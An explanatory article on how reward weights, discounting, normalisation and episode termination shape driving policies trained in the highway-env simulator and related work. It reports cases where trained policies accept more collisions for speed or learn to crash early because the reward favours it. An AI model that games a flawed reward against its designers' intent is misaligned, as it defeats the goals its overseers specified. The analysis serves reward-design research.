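# How the relative size of rewards and penalties shapes driving policies learned in a highway simulator

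## Learning to drive in a highway simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Researchers who work on automated driving use this method to train policies, which are rules that pick the car's next manoeuvre from what it observes. They usually train in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage. A person has to define the reward, which for highway driving commonly includes a reward for speed, a small reward for keeping to a preferred lane and a penalty for collisions. The relative sizes of these amounts strongly influence whether the trained car hangs back, overtakes or collides.

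Highway-env, a small open-source simulator maintained by the non-profit Farama Foundation, is convenient for studying this question because its reward fits on one line and anyone can change the numbers in it. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) designed their own reward for the simulator. It responds to events such as ten steps spent outside the right lane, and they trained cars under several settings of its rewards and penalties.

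### One episode

An episode is one run of the simulation. In highway-env, the car starts at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in a random lane, and the policy receives its first observation. According to the Farama Foundation's *Observations* page, the default observation is a table with one row for the car and four for other vehicles nearby. Each row holds a flag for whether a vehicle is present, two coordinates and two velocities. The table omits vehicles behind the car. The policy uses these twenty-five numbers to pick an action, such as moving one lane to the right. The simulator then advances the traffic by one second and returns a reward for that second and the next observation. This cycle repeats until the episode ends.

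Gómez Ruiz and colleagues define a policy more exactly, as a probability distribution over actions given the current state, so the same situation can lead to different actions. Their formal set-up also assumes that the car observes the full state of the environment. This is an idealisation, because the default road has fifty other vehicles and the table has room for only four.

Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

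return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The choice of γ matters a good deal. The training script in the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* guide uses 0.8, at which a reward ten seconds away keeps about 11% of its value. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues list 0.99, at which the same reward keeps about 90%. A policy trained with the lower figure has little to gain from giving up speed now for the sake of anything beyond the next several seconds.

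Two training algorithms are common in work with this simulator. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return from each possible action, and the finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the action probabilities directly. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. The Farama Foundation's script uses DQN and trains for 20,000 decisions, which takes about 25 minutes on a laptop. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues used PPO and list 500,000 steps. Both networks are small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

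Neither algorithm guarantees the best policy for a given reward, so a trained car may drive badly for reasons other than the reward. In the Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer reports getting "reasonable but sub-optimal policies" from the default table and a plain network. The developer suspects the order of the rows, because the network treats the same scene as new when the vehicles are listed in a different order, and cannot reuse what it has learned.

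### The road and its traffic

The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page lists default settings of four lanes and fifty other vehicles. An episode ends after 40 seconds or as soon as the car crashes. The policy makes one decision per second, and the simulator computes fifteen frames of motion for each decision.

The policy chooses among five actions: left, right, faster, slower and idle. Each sets a target lane or speed, which a built-in controller tracks, so the policy never steers or uses the pedals directly. An action that is unavailable, such as moving left from the leftmost lane, counts as idle, according to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* lists three target speeds, 20, 25 and 30 m/s. The policy therefore learns something closer to operating a cruise control than to full driving. This makes the effect of the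 reward easier to see, because the policy's behaviour depends on fewer other skills.

The other vehicles follow two fixed rules and do not learn. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page describes both rules. The first, the Intelligent Driver Model, governs acceleration: a vehicle speeds up towards its preferred speed and brakes as the gap to the vehicle in front shrinks towards a desired gap. This gap is 10 metres plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds, plus an allowance when the vehicle is closing on the one ahead. At a steady 22 m/s it is 43 metres. The second rule, MOBIL, governs lane changes. A vehicle changes lanes if the new lane lets it accelerate noticeably more and the vehicle that would end up behind it need not brake too hard. MOBIL has a "politeness" coefficient for the inconvenience a lane change causes other drivers, but the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*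 sets it to zero, so vehicles change lanes only for their own gain.

In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, each simulated vehicle starts at a random speed between 70% and 80% of the speed limit and keeps that as its target speed. The limit on this road is 30 m/s, so the traffic starts at 21 to 24 m/s. Of the learning car's three available speeds, 20 m/s is slower than all of this traffic and the other two are faster.

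### The default reward

Most highway-env tasks use a reward with two terms, which the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page gives as

R = a·(v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − b·collision

where v is the car's speed, v_min and v_max are the ends of the range in which speed earns something, and "collision" is 1 if the car has crashed and 0 otherwise. The numbers a and b are reward weights: each multiplies one term. The multi-lane highway task adds a third term for the lane. Its defaults are 0.4 for speed, rising in a straight line from nothing at 20 m/s to the full amount at 30 m/s; 0.1 for the rightmost lane, falling in equal steps to nothing at the leftmost; and −1 for a collision, so that the collision penalty is 1. These are current values. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* list version 1.12.1, of August 2026, as the latest, and record no change to this reward in it or in the larger July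 release, which corrected the way traffic detects its neighbours in several other tasks.

The arithmetic for three single steps runs as follows.

| Step | Speed | Lane | Collision | Raw reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s in the leftmost lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m/s in the rightmost lane | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Crash at 30 m/s in the rightmost lane | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.9 to −0.5 |

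The crash row needs some explanation. In the code that the Farama Foundation publishes for this task, the collision term does not cancel the other two, so a car that crashes still collects its lane credit for that second and possibly some speed credit as well. How much speed credit depends on the moment of impact. A crashed car brakes hard and falls from 30 to below 20 m/s in under half a second, while the simulator reads the speed only at the end of the full second. A crash at 20 m/s in the leftmost lane costs the whole point. (By default the simulator also rescales these raw sums to lie between 0 and 1.)

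Within the rewarded speed range, each extra metre per second adds 0.04 to the reward per step, so the full bonus for driving in the rightmost lane is worth the same as 2.5 m/s of extra speed. The direct penalty for a crash cancels the reward from two seconds of perfect driving. A crash also ends the episode, and the future reward lost can be much larger than the direct penalty.

### Why the three goals conflict

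On an empty road, the car could earn the maximum reward by driving at 30 m/s in the right-hand lane for forty seconds, but traffic makes this impossible. At 30 m/s the car closes on every vehicle ahead at 6 to 9 m/s, so a 43-metre gap disappears after five to seven decisions, and the car must then brake, change lanes or crash. At 20 m/s it does not catch up with other vehicles, but it earns no speed reward. At 25 m/s it earns half the speed reward and closes on traffic slowly. The target speed therefore almost entirely determines how often the car gets into situations where a mistake causes a collision.

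The bonus for driving in the rightmost lane can also conflict with the reward for speed. Suppose a slow vehicle is doing 22.5 m/s in that lane. Following it earns 0.2 per second, made up of 0.1 for speed and 0.1 for the lane. Passing it at 30 m/s in the next lane earns about 0.47 per second. Under the default weights, the lane bonus is therefore far too small to keep a car behind slow traffic, and only the danger of the manoeuvre might do so. A designer who cared about lane discipline would have to increase the bonus, and the car would then give up some speed.

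Gómez Ruiz and colleagues name the same three goals and describe them as "often in competition with one another". Such conflicts also arise outside this simulator. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys rewards for automated driving and describes combining many objectives into a single reward, and resolving the conflicts between them, as one of the field's main challenges. It also finds that researchers give this step too little attention.

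The designers of highway-env deliberately keep its reward simple. They write on the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page that finding a reward that yields realistic driving is a hard problem they do not try to solve, and that they prefer one "as simple and straightforward as possible". For example, the reward includes nothing for keeping a gap from the vehicle in front. They expect policies to learn to keep one anyway, because that vehicle may brake at any time and a policy that leaves room will crash less.

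A designer who rewards a following gap directly must decide how large it should be at every speed and in every kind of traffic, and will probably get some of it wrong. Letting the policy learn a gap from the crash penalty avoids this, but a gap emerges only to the extent that the penalty is large compared with the reward for the speed that a larger gap gives up. If the penalty is small enough and the reward is otherwise unchanged, the best policy may well be to tailgate. The designers' argument also gives no reason to expect the learned distance to be one that a human passenger would accept.

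### Reward, specification and metric

The reward, the specification and the evaluation metric are easily confused, but they don't necessarily agree. The reward is what training maximises. The specification is what the designer wants, perhaps that the car should never crash, should drive fast when the road allows it and should otherwise keep right. An evaluation metric is what somebody measures after training, such as the share of test episodes that end in a collision.

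Designers can check the reward against the specification before any training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends evaluating a proposed reward function independently of the algorithm that will optimise it, and for highway-env this can be done by hand. A car that drives at 30 m/s in the rightmost lane and crashes in the 38th second collects 0.5 for each of 37 seconds and then loses at most 1, so its raw, undiscounted return is at least 17.5. A car that drives in the same lane at 25 m/s for the full 40 seconds without incident earns 0.3 per second, or 12 in total. The drive that ends in a crash therefore has the higher return, and the simulator's default rescaling does not change that order. If the specification puts safety first, this reward conflicts with it, and an algorithm that optimises the reward well will not correct the conflict.

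The return is a poor metric for a related reason. It changes with the weights even if the car drives the same way. For a car at 25 m/s in the rightmost lane, doubling the speed weight raises the raw reward per second from 0.3 to 0.5 but lowers the rescaled reward from about 0.87 to 0.79, because the rescaling uses the weights. Comparing runs with different weights therefore requires quantities that do not depend on the weights. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract* shows that at every step the simulator reports the car's speed, whether it has crashed and the value of each reward term before weighting. A researcher can use these to compute a collision rate, an average speed or the time spent in each lane, whatever the reward was.

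Even a good metric covers only part of a specification. A car that alternates between racing and crawling can have an acceptable average speed, and tailgating for forty seconds doesn't affect the collision rate if the car never crashes. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore write their driving requirements as formulas in a temporal logic. They use short formulas in the reward during training and separate, longer ones to judge whole episodes.

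## What the size of a reward changes

Multiplying every reward in a driving simulator by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, meaning the one with the highest expected return. Changing one weight relative to the others, for instance by raising only the collision penalty, can make a different policy the best one. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step can also change the best policy if a crash ends the episode.

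### Multiplying every reward

Suppose every reward doubles. Every possible drive then has twice its old return, and the drive that came out on top still does. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) sketches a proof in terms of Q, the expected return from taking an action in a given state and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(state, action) = reward + γ · (expected Q of the best action in the next state)

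If we multiply every reward by a positive number m, then m·Q solves the new Bellman equation. This scales all the action values by the same factor, so the action with the highest value in each state stays the same.

In highway-env, speed, lane and collision weights of 4, 1 and −10 therefore have the same best policy as the default 0.4, 0.1 and −1. With the simulator's default normalisation, they even produce identical rewards. The Farama Foundation's source code maps the lowest raw reward to 0 and the highest to 1:

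normalised reward = (raw reward + b) / (a + c + b)

where a is the speed weight, c the lane weight and b the collision penalty. With the default weights, this adds 1 to every raw reward and divides the result by 1.5. Multiplying all three weights by ten multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by ten, and nothing changes. With normalisation switched off, the best policy is still the same, although the absolute size of rewards can affect how well a network learns.

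### Changing one weight

Raising only the collision penalty from 1 to 10 means that a crash cancels 25 seconds of full-speed reward instead of 2.5. Whether this changes the best policy depends on which policies are available. Two invented policies show why, leaving out lanes and discounting. A bold policy collects the equivalent of 30 seconds at full speed per episode, worth 0.4 per second, and crashes in 40% of episodes. Its average return is therefore 12 − 0.4b, where b is the collision penalty. A timid policy collects the equivalent of 10 seconds and never crashes, for a return of 4. The bold policy has the higher return at penalties of both 1 and 10, and the timid policy overtakes it only when the penalty passes 20.

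*BXRL* (2026) describes a training run in which a driving policy came to accept more collisions in exchange for speed. The PPO policy, trained in a highway simulator called HighJax, first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane. Its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37 over the first million steps and reached 0.85 by four million. The policy then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra speed added more to its return than the extra collisions took away. The reward weights stayed fixed during the run, so it does not show how large a collision penalty would have stopped the policy from speeding up.

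### Adding a constant to every step

If every episode lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant k to each reward adds the same total to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies cannot change. The same is true of a task that never ends, where the constant adds k/(1 − γ) to every policy's return and γ is the discount factor. But when some episodes end early, longer episodes include the constant more times. A positive constant then favours policies that keep the episode going, and a negative one favours policies that end it.

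Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with a small grid world in which a program receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If the reward per step changes to +1, every best policy avoids the goal, because reaching it would end the rewards. Adding 2 to the reward for each step reverses the task, even though the differences between the rewards of individual steps stay the same.

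The reversal happens because the added constant does not change the value of an ended episode, which is fixed at zero. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training agile driving without resets, explains how this affects Q-learning, the method behind DQN. After an ordinary step, the training target for Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. After a collision that ends the episode, the target is the reward alone. The algorithm in effect assigns the crashed car zero reward from then on, and compares that with the return a surviving car can expect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the same convention explicit by adding an endless series of zero-reward steps after termination. Without such a fixed reference point, an arbitrary constant in a learned reward can determine whether ending the episode is desirable.

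Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in highway-env, because a crash ends the episode. Negative rewards may make it attractive to crash early, and adding a large enough constant would make those rewards positive. The developers forbid negative rewards for this reason on the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, but they also justify normalisation there on the ground that "the optimal policy is invariant by scaling and shifting rewards". The claim about shifting is wrong in general for tasks that end at a crash. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* contains the same overstatement. Its lemma covers shifts as well as multiplication, but the equation in its proof has a next state after every action, so it does not apply to an episode that a crash cuts short.

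Subtracting 0.5 from every raw reward in highway-env shows what its developers fear. Perfect driving then earns 0, and everything else earns a negative reward. A car stuck behind traffic at 20 m/s in the leftmost lane receives −0.5 per second, which adds up to −50 with a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit. Crashing immediately gives −1.5 and ends the episode. If the car cannot get past the traffic, the best policy is to crash.

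The web page *Reward Redesign* describes a very similar result in a small project. Its author trained a car in the traffic simulator SUMO with a reward made up entirely of penalties, about −0.5 per step over 5,000 steps, and a collision penalty of 1. Crashing at step 100 avoided about 2,400 points of further per-step penalties, and the policy learned to collide early. Discounting at 0.99 would reduce the amount avoided to about 50, still far more than the collision penalty. The author's remedy was to subtract each step's penalty from the largest possible per-step penalty and rescale the result to between 0 and 1. A crash then gives a reward of 0, the minimum. This is one person's account of one project, but the arithmetic shows that the original reward favored crashing early.

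Adding a constant to the reward need not change the best policy, provided the step that ends the episode gets a different addition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that an addition leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(state), where Φ assigns a number to each state. In tasks that can end, a standard way to preserve this result is to set Φ to zero in every final state. A constant k fits the form on ordinary steps if Φ is −k/(1 − γ) in all other states. On the step that ends the episode, the formula then gives k/(1 − γ) instead of k. For a constant of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the car would have to receive an extra 100 when it crashes, to make up for the constant it would have received on all future steps. Highway-env makes no such correction, so its normalisation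 makes the effective penalty for crashing larger than the raw weights suggest.

### The break-even crash probability

Calculating the break-even crash probability shows how much the size of a reward matters. This is the crash risk per decision at which two ways of driving would be equally good. The calculation makes the following assumptions.

- Fast driving earns a speed bonus a on every decision and crashes with the same probability p each time.
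- Slow driving earns no speed bonus and never crashes.
- Both cars stay in the leftmost lane, which pays nothing.
- A crash costs b and ends the episode, but the car still collects the speed bonus for that step.
- There is no time limit.

With raw rewards, slow driving has a return of zero. The expected return V of fast driving satisfies

V = a − p·b + γ·(1 − p)·V

because each decision earns a, costs b with probability p, and leads to another decision with probability 1 − p. Fast driving is worth exactly zero when a = p·b, so the break-even probability is

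p = a/b

The slow car has no future reward to lose, so the comparison depends only on the bonus and the penalty for a single decision, not on the discount factor.

With normalised rewards, the division by a + c + b can be left out, because it multiplies everything by the same number. The added b cannot. The slow car now earns b on every step, which is worth b/(1 − γ) in total. The fast car earns a + b on a step it survives and only a on the step when it crashes:

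V = a + (1 − p)·b + γ·(1 − p)·V

Setting V equal to b/(1 − γ) and rearranging gives a = p·b/(1 − γ), or

p = (a/b)·(1 − γ)

Each additional decision to drive fast earns a reward of a, but with probability p it forfeits all future rewards for staying on the road. At a discount factor of 0.99, those future rewards total a hundred times the penalty for one crash.

The table gives results for the default penalty and for one ten times as large. The lower two rows use the lane bonus of 0.1 instead of the speed bonus, and compare a car that takes a risk to stay in the rightmost lane with one that drives safely in the leftmost lane, both at 20 m/s.

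| Bonus per decision | Collision penalty | Raw rewards | Normalised, discount 0.8 | Normalised, discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (full speed) | 1 | 40% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 (full speed) | 10 | 4% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 (rightmost lane) | 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 (rightmost lane) | 10 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

At one decision per second, a car with a 40% risk per decision would last 2.5 seconds on average, one with an 8% risk 12.5 seconds, and one with a 0.4% risk a little over four minutes. The same speed weight and penalty can make any of these risks acceptable, depending on the discount factor and whether normalisation is on, which a user may never have thought of as safety settings. Raising the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of twenty, more than a tenfold increase in the penalty does.

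People use combinations close to those in the table. The example in the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* guide uses the default weights and normalisation with a discount factor of 0.8. Toadere's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation* (2025), uses the same weights and discount factor. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) keeps the speed and lane weights at 0.4 and 0.1 but sets the penalty to 10 and normalises rewards to the range 0 to 1. With those settings, a car at 20 m/s in the leftmost lane earns about 0.95 per step for not crashing, and accelerating to 30 m/s adds less than 0.04.

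Zolfagharian and colleagues used a trained policy to test a monitor that predicts crashes. In 222 of the 4,000 episodes they sampled from the policy, the car hit another vehicle. At about 29 decisions per episode, this is roughly 0.2% per decision. The break-even probability is the risk at which a particular gamble stops being worth taking. The measured crash rate can't be used to test the table because it averages over many decisions with hardly any risk and includes crashes caused by imperfect training.

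### Steady payments and other complications

The leftmost lane was a convenient choice, because any steady payment acts like an added constant. If both cars earn an extra k on every step, including the step of a crash, the break-even probability for raw rewards becomes

p = a / (b + γ·k/(1 − γ))

Setting k equal to b gives the result for normalised rewards. Setting k to 0.1 puts both cars in the rightmost lane with raw rewards, and the 40% falls to about 29% at a discount factor of 0.8 and to 3.7% at 0.99. A lane bonus meant to encourage tidy driving also discourages crashing, since a crashed car can't receive it. With normalised rewards, the lane bonus has little effect, lowering 8% to 7.4% and 0.4% to 0.36%, because normalisation already gives the car ten times as much for surviving.

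The formula also shows how easily a fixed collision penalty can lose its effect when k is negative. At a discount factor of 0.99, a deduction of just over 0.01 per step cancels a collision penalty of 1. With any larger deduction, a car that would otherwise drive slowly gets a higher return by crashing. At a discount factor of 0.8, the deduction has to reach 0.25 to cancel the same penalty.

If the crashing car loses its speed bonus for that second, the 40% figure for raw rewards drops to 29%, but the normalised figures barely change. Assuming a constant crash risk is a more serious simplification. In the simulator, the danger of driving at 30 m/s depends on the gap ahead and on whether the next lane is free, and a good policy speeds up when the risk is low and slows down when it is high. The break-even probability is therefore better understood as a threshold for each decision to speed up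 or slow down than as a choice between two styles of driving.

Highway-env's code reports the 40-second timeout separately from a crash, so a training algorithm can treat them differently. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, do this in their own simulator. When an episode of 20 to 40 seconds runs out, they add the network's estimate of the return still to come, as if the drive continued. The calculation without a time limit applies to this approach. If the algorithm treats the timeout as the end of the drive, a crash forfeits less future reward as the episode goes on. With normalised default weights and a discount factor of 0.99, one fast decision followed by slow driving breaks even at a crash risk of 1.2% at the start of the episode and 40% on the last decision.

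### What happens to a car that crashes

Other simulators offer alternatives to ending the episode after a collision. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) discuss three for GPUDrive, a simulator built on recorded traffic scenes. GPUDrive can ignore the collision and let the car drive on, stop the car where it is, or remove it from the scene, with or without a penalty. The researchers use self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the controlled cars, up to 64 at a time. Each car has about nine seconds to reach a goal without hitting another car or the edge of the road.

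If the simulator ignores collisions, only a penalty discourages them. Cornelisse and colleagues used this setting in their main experiments, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for each collision or off-road event. Leaving discounting aside, a car that reaches its goal cleanly scores 1, a car that hits something once on the way scores 0.25, and a car that stands still scores 0. A single collision therefore removes most of the reward, but it is still better than never arriving.

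They describe a problem with this option early in training. A car that acts at random is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, so nearly everything it experiences is negative. The network's estimates of future return become too low, and PPO lowers the probability of the actions that preceded the penalties, such as strong acceleration. The cars may then learn to freeze. They suggest using enough random exploration that some cars reach their goals early on and the rewards offset the penalties. Cars that drive on after a crash also spend training time in situations from which they learn little.

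Removing crashed cars avoids the pessimism because it needs no negative rewards. A removed car cannot reach its goal, so a collision loses it the 1 point it might have earned. At the start of training most cars receive zero, but eventually a few reach their goals by accident, and training then raises the probability of the actions that got them there. However, most cars vanish within ten steps at first, so the simulation has to restart often, which slows it down. The policy may also rarely encounter situations beyond the point where a crash is likely, and it may behave unrealistically if someone later uses it in a simulator that leaves crashed cars on the road.

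Stopping the car after a crash comes closest to what happens in a real collision. The stopped car also loses its future reward because it cannot reach its goal, but it stays in the way, so the other cars have to learn to drive around it. If cars were rewarded for lane position instead of for reaching their goals, a stopped car could keep collecting reward.

Cornelisse and colleagues offer this comparison as practical advice and report no experiment that trains the same policy under all three options. Their main result, a collision rate of 0.44% on 10,000 unseen scenes with 99.8% of goals reached, shows that ignoring collisions can work well when combined with a penalty for them, but not that the other options would have done worse.

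The choice also determines whether adding a constant to the rewards matters. If highway-env let a crashed car drive on as before, a crash would not cut off later rewards, so the break-even probability would be a/b with or without normalisation. The developers' statement about shifting rewards would then be true.

Removing a crashed car without a penalty discourages crashing only when a surviving car has something to gain. In GPUDrive, a surviving car can still reach its goal. In highway-env with raw rewards and no collision penalty, a car that drives slowly in the leftmost lane earns nothing and would lose nothing by crashing, so driving fast would be better than driving slowly, however high the risk of a crash. Careful fast driving would still be better than reckless fast driving, because a crash ends the speed reward.

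Many designs combine removal with an explicit penalty. *SceneFactory* (2026) describes a simulator that takes a vehicle off the road and sets all its later rewards to zero if it falls, tips over or drifts too far. The simulator also deducts 10 points, compared with the 45 it awards for reaching the goal. The designers adjusted their weights many times before settling on them.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) keeps the collision penalty small so that a policy early in training is not punished for starting to drive, which could make it freeze, the danger that Cornelisse and colleagues also describe. A car receives one point for each percent of its route that it completes, up to 100, and a collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point. A crash halfway along the route forfeits up to 50 points of future reward, so the explicit penalty hardly matters at that stage. When 1% of the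 route is left, the car has only 1 point of future reward to lose, and the explicit penalty is half of the total loss from a crash.

Sisask and colleagues end a car's drive after a collision only if its collision coefficient is 0.5 or more. They draw this coefficient at random between 0 and 1 for each car, and the penalty for a collision is the coefficient multiplied by 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second. They justify ending the drive by pointing out that a real drive ends after a crash. At 10 m/s, a car with a coefficient of 0.49 loses 0.98 points in a collision and a car with a coefficient of 0.50 loses 1 point, but the second car also loses everything it would have earned afterwards. The effective penalty therefore jumps at a coefficient of 0.5, although the written penalty rises smoothly.

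## The collision risk a reward function accepts

The break-even probability compares two ways of driving over a single decision. A similar calculation for whole trips gives the crash rate above which leaving the car parked earns more reward than driving, and it requires no training. Knox, Allievi, Banzhaf, Schmitt and Stone describe two tests of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (preprint 2021, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023) and apply them to reward functions that other researchers published between 2017 and 2020.

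### A parked car and a crash

The first test compares the undiscounted returns of two trips. In one, the car drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return.

A reward function can easily fail this test. In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and then loses 1 point in a crash. It finishes with 3 points, while a parked car gets none.

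In a realistic case from a 2019 highway-driving paper, the reward function gives up to 1 point per time step for speed and deducts 10 for a collision. If the car drives 1 km at 80 km/h before crashing, it collects more than 650 points, assuming thirty time steps per second. That rate is a guess, because the paper's first author did not know the true figure, but even at one step per second the car would collect about 25 points, well above the penalty.

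That car could not drive slower than 40 km/h, so the researchers replaced parking with not deploying the car at all, for a return of 0. The same substitution is necessary in highway-env. A car that drives at 30 m/s in the rightmost lane and crashes in the twentieth second has a raw return of about 9, which is above 0, so the default reward fails the test. It also fails with normalisation, because no drive can then score below 0. If the alternative is instead 40 seconds of slow driving in the leftmost lane, the crashing car still has the higher return with raw rewards (about 9, against 0), but the slow car has the higher return with normalised rewards (about 27, against about 19).

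### From returns to kilometres

A reward function can pass the first test and still tolerate a great many crashes. The second test finds the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

G is the return of each kind of trip, and p is now the share of trips that succeed, so a higher p means a stricter reward function. Rearranging gives

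p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

At that success rate the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds half a trip length:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length in km

Suppose a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, as in Knox's lecture. Then p is 50/60, or about 0.83, which means five successful trips for each crash. If a trip is 1 km long, the threshold is 5.5 km per collision. A car that crashed on every tenth trip would have an expected return of 4, which is better than staying parked, though few people would accept that risk.

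Cornelisse and colleagues cite a figure of about 800,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and one study of San Francisco put the distance at 24,800 km per crash. The return for a crash would have to be about −8 million to raise the threshold in the example to 800,000 km.

### Results for nine published functions

The researchers surveyed 19 papers and examined ten closely, nine of which gave enough information for the tests. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for a trip that ended in a crash than for staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety hardly applies. No threshold for acceptable collision risk can be calculated for these seven, because driving would earn more than staying parked even if every trip ended in a crash.

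The other two have thresholds of 0.11 and 1.02 km per collision. The lower figure belongs to a 2018 function for crossing intersections, which pays 1 point for getting across and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 per time step. The higher one belongs to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving among pedestrians. Its collision penalty is over 2,000 points at typical speed, which sounds severe. But a car that stands still until time runs out loses 120 points, a successful trip loses only about 31, and trips are just 40 metres long. About 25 successful trips, or 1 km of driving, therefore make up for a crash. (The appendix misprints the return of the crashing trip as −515.71. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which agrees with the published threshold.)

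None of the nine functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. LeTS-Drive, the strictest, would accept about 2,000 times that driver's crash frequency. The drunk teenager's rate of roughly one collision per 2,000 km is a rough estimate, which the researchers made by multiplying the crash rate of drivers that age by 37 to allow for alcohol. They also had to assume many trip lengths and speeds, and a fixed penalty looks more lenient on a 20-metre trip than on a long one. Police reports leave out minor bumps that a simulator counts as collisions. Such errors could change the results considerably, but probably not by a factor of 2,000.

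At 30 m/s, highway-env's break-even crash risk of 8% per second means one crash every 375 metres on average, and its break-even risk of 0.4% per second means one every 7.5 km.

| Reward function | Alternative to the risky drive | Distance per collision at equal return |
|---|---|---|
| Highway-env, raw rewards | Driving at 20 m/s | 75 m |
| Highway-env, normalised, discount 0.8 | Driving at 20 m/s | 375 m |
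| Highway-env, normalised, discount 0.99 | Driving at 20 m/s | 7.5 km |
| Intersection crossing (2018) | Standing still | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | Standing still | 1.02 km |

The upper and lower rows measure different things. Highway-env appears stricter than LeTS-Drive at a discount factor of 0.99 only because its slow car keeps earning reward while it avoids the risk. When the alternative is a car that never sets out, highway-env's default reward fails the first test and has no threshold.

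### Reward functions since then

Later work has mostly built on these tests without repeating the count. In 2024, Knox still gave the result as seven of nine. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* repeats the argument that a car stuck behind an obstacle may earn more by crashing than by waiting. It also notes that the size of a collision penalty is hard to interpret on its own, but it includes no new count. The published proportions therefore describe reward functions that are now at least six years old.

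Some newer reward functions are simple enough to check by hand. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for arriving and penalties of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car scores 0, a policy matches it on these amounts alone with two successful trips for every five vehicle collisions, and the additional rewards for speed and progress lower that threshold. The calculation ignores any other safeguard in the training method. In the self-play reward of Sisask and colleagues, each waypoint earns 0.25 points and the penalty for hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s is at most 2, so a car that passes more than eight waypoints before such a crash outscores a parked one.

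*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a penalty for risky situations to the reward, so that the car loses reward before it hits anything. Even with the full reward, the car collided in 38.8% of drives in the denser of two reported traffic settings, compared with about 62% for two simpler versions.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the ordering test into a graded score. A person ranks several trips, or lotteries over trips, and the score measures how well that ranking agrees with the ranking by expected return, from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement. In a study that used a small grid world rather than a driving task, 11 practitioners picked reward functions that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the score.

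A graded score can obscure the disagreement that matters most. In the earlier example, a person might rank success first, then the parked car, then a 10% chance of crashing, then a certain crash. The reward function swaps the middle two. Five of the six pairs agree, for a score of 0.67, but the sixth determines whether an unsafe car should drive. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) goes further and uses people's preferences to rule out weights that contradict them. This method could enforce a realistic risk tolerance, but only if the questions cover risks as small as one crash in several hundred thousand kilometres, and people may not answer such questions consistently.

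### When the car learns not to move

One objection to realistic penalties is that they may stop a policy from driving before it has learned to drive well. On the 1 km trip with a crash return of −8 million, a policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips is far better than any beginner, but its expected return is about −790, while a parked car scores 0. The training algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is not fit to drive, stop driving, and so never get the experience it needs to improve.

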